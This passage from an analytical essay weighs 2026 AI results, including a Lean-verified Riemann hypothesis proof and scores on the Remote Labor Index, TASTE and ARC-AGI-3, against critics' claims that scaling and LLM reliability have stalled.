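of its lines, or about one in 25 million. No LLM is known to be anywhere near that reliable. With Lean, the model can make mistakes constantly, as long as it eventually finds a version of each step that the checker accepts.

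A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step follows from basic logical axioms, so an argument that only looks convincing fails. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The result of the check can also serve as the score in reinforcement learning.

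A proof checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, before several checkers went through the proof.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't explain why the result is true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objects that the proof doesn't answer "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Coveney and Succi, who want science to put more weight on insight and understanding, would presumably agree. This is a fair complaint about the value of the result, but the result is still correct.

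The energy involved need not be large. OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of "Pro-level" compute per question, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*. Suppose each question occupied a whole server drawing 10 kilowatts, and that OpenAI tried all 500. The energy per solved problem, leaving out training, is then

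500 × 3 × 10 / 90 = 167 kilowatt-hours

A person doing office work uses about as much energy in 130 hours, counting food, computer, office and upbringing. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, the result would still be tiny compared with the output of a power station.

Most of science has nothing like Lean. To find out whether a proposed drug works, a biologist has to run an experiment, which may take months and produce an ambiguous result. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that LLMs will soon be reliable across the sciences.

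### Shukla's 90 percent

Shukla wrote that the next generation of models would be "marginally better at drastically higher cost", and advised companies to work on deployment instead of choosing better models. The prediction was about general benchmarks, and models made large gains on tests other than MMLU-Pro. It would be almost certain to come true for MMLU-Pro alone, because a model that scores about 90 percent can gain at most about 10 points.

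The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models. A company that followed the advice not to worry about which model it used might therefore have got about half as many acceptable projects as it would have with Fable 5.2.

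Prices don't fit the prediction either. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). At three input tokens for each output token, that averages $20 per million tokens, about half of what GPT-4 cost in 2023. Astra may generate far more tokens per task than GPT-4, so a finished task could still cost more.

Shukla expected further gains from longer thinking at inference, better training after pre-training, and combining different methods, and was largely right about 2026. But Shukla mistakenly treated a ceiling on one exam as a limit on what the next models could do.

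### Work that models still do badly

The Remote Labor Index also supports the critics. The best model fails to produce work a client would accept on 58.7 percent of projects. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the failure rate fell by only two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. Because the error-and-energy objection is about error rates, the drop in failures is the more relevant figure.

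Models are also poor judges of research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Chance alone would move a score on 92 pairs by about 5 points either way, so 60 percent is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A model that can prove theorems but can't pick worthwhile questions would still need people to direct its research.

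Controlling a body is a third weakness, although a definition of AGI based on intellectual tasks may not require it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is impressive for a language model but far too unreliable for a machine that works near people.

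A specialised system can beat a neural network on both accuracy and energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program solved the three-block version 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural robot model. On a four-block version that neither had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. The puzzle follows exact rules, which suits a planning program, so the energy saving would probably be smaller for work whose rules nobody can write down.

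Even a long list of successes might not amount to general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that a model can match people's answers through a quite different process. In their example, people and LLMs often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts. Such differences matter in unfamiliar cases, where two processes that usually agree may produce different answers. They matter less for a task such as writing a proof, because others can check the proof without knowing how the model found it.

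### Was scaling pre-training enough?

By late 2026 Marcus had changed his complaint. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he now says that nobody relies only on making models larger, but that the companies give the public the false impression that they do. He calls the new systems neurosymbolic because they surround a neural network with ordinary programming. On this view, the Riemann proof is a success for the hybrid approach he recommended in 2022, since a neural network proposed the steps and a rule-following program checked them.

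A harness is the ordinary program around a model that runs its tools and stores its notes. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that models have never seen before, helps separate the harness's contribution from the model's. The foundation that runs the test scores each model twice, once with a minimal harness that is the same for all models and once with a harness adapted to the memory functions that the developer built for that model.

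| Model, November 2026 | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The better harness removed about nine tenths of Fable's shortfall and nearly all of Gemini's without any change to the models. But the best score with the minimal harness rose from 0.5 percent in March to 81.2 percent in November, and that gain came from the models. The scores don't show how much of it came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

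Infobae also gives a small example of an error that is easier to remove with a rule than with scale. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, which it did 93 percent of the time. A programmed rule that blocked every other format raised that to 100 percent. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code from its harness with each new model. He says most of what remains, apart from the interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

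The accusation that companies hide their use of harnesses is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about them. Marcus has a better case on the narrower point about pre-training alone. GPT-4.5 was the clearest public trial of much larger pre-training with little else, and OpenAI then moved on to other methods. No leading company seems to be repeating the trial, so nobody is likely to learn how far pre-training alone could have gone.

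Marcus also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in a 2026 talk that he would bet there is another new architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer (the design behind today's LLMs) was over earlier networks. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The headline goes further than Altman's statement, because someone can believe a better architecture exists and still think the present one would reach AGI more slowly or at greater cost.

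Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view. In February 2026 he restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the amount of training. The 2026 results fit this hypothesis if "training" includes reinforcement learning, which also improves with compute. They also fit Marcus's view if a proof checker or a harness counts as a new method, so much of the disagreement is about how to classify these additions.

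The two sides disagree more about where the gains will spread. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models will solve the hardest theorems while struggling to plan a wedding. Both views predict that AI will prove more theorems, so further proofs can't decide between them. A large rise in scores on TASTE, where no program can check the answer, would be evidence against the gains staying in mathematics and code.
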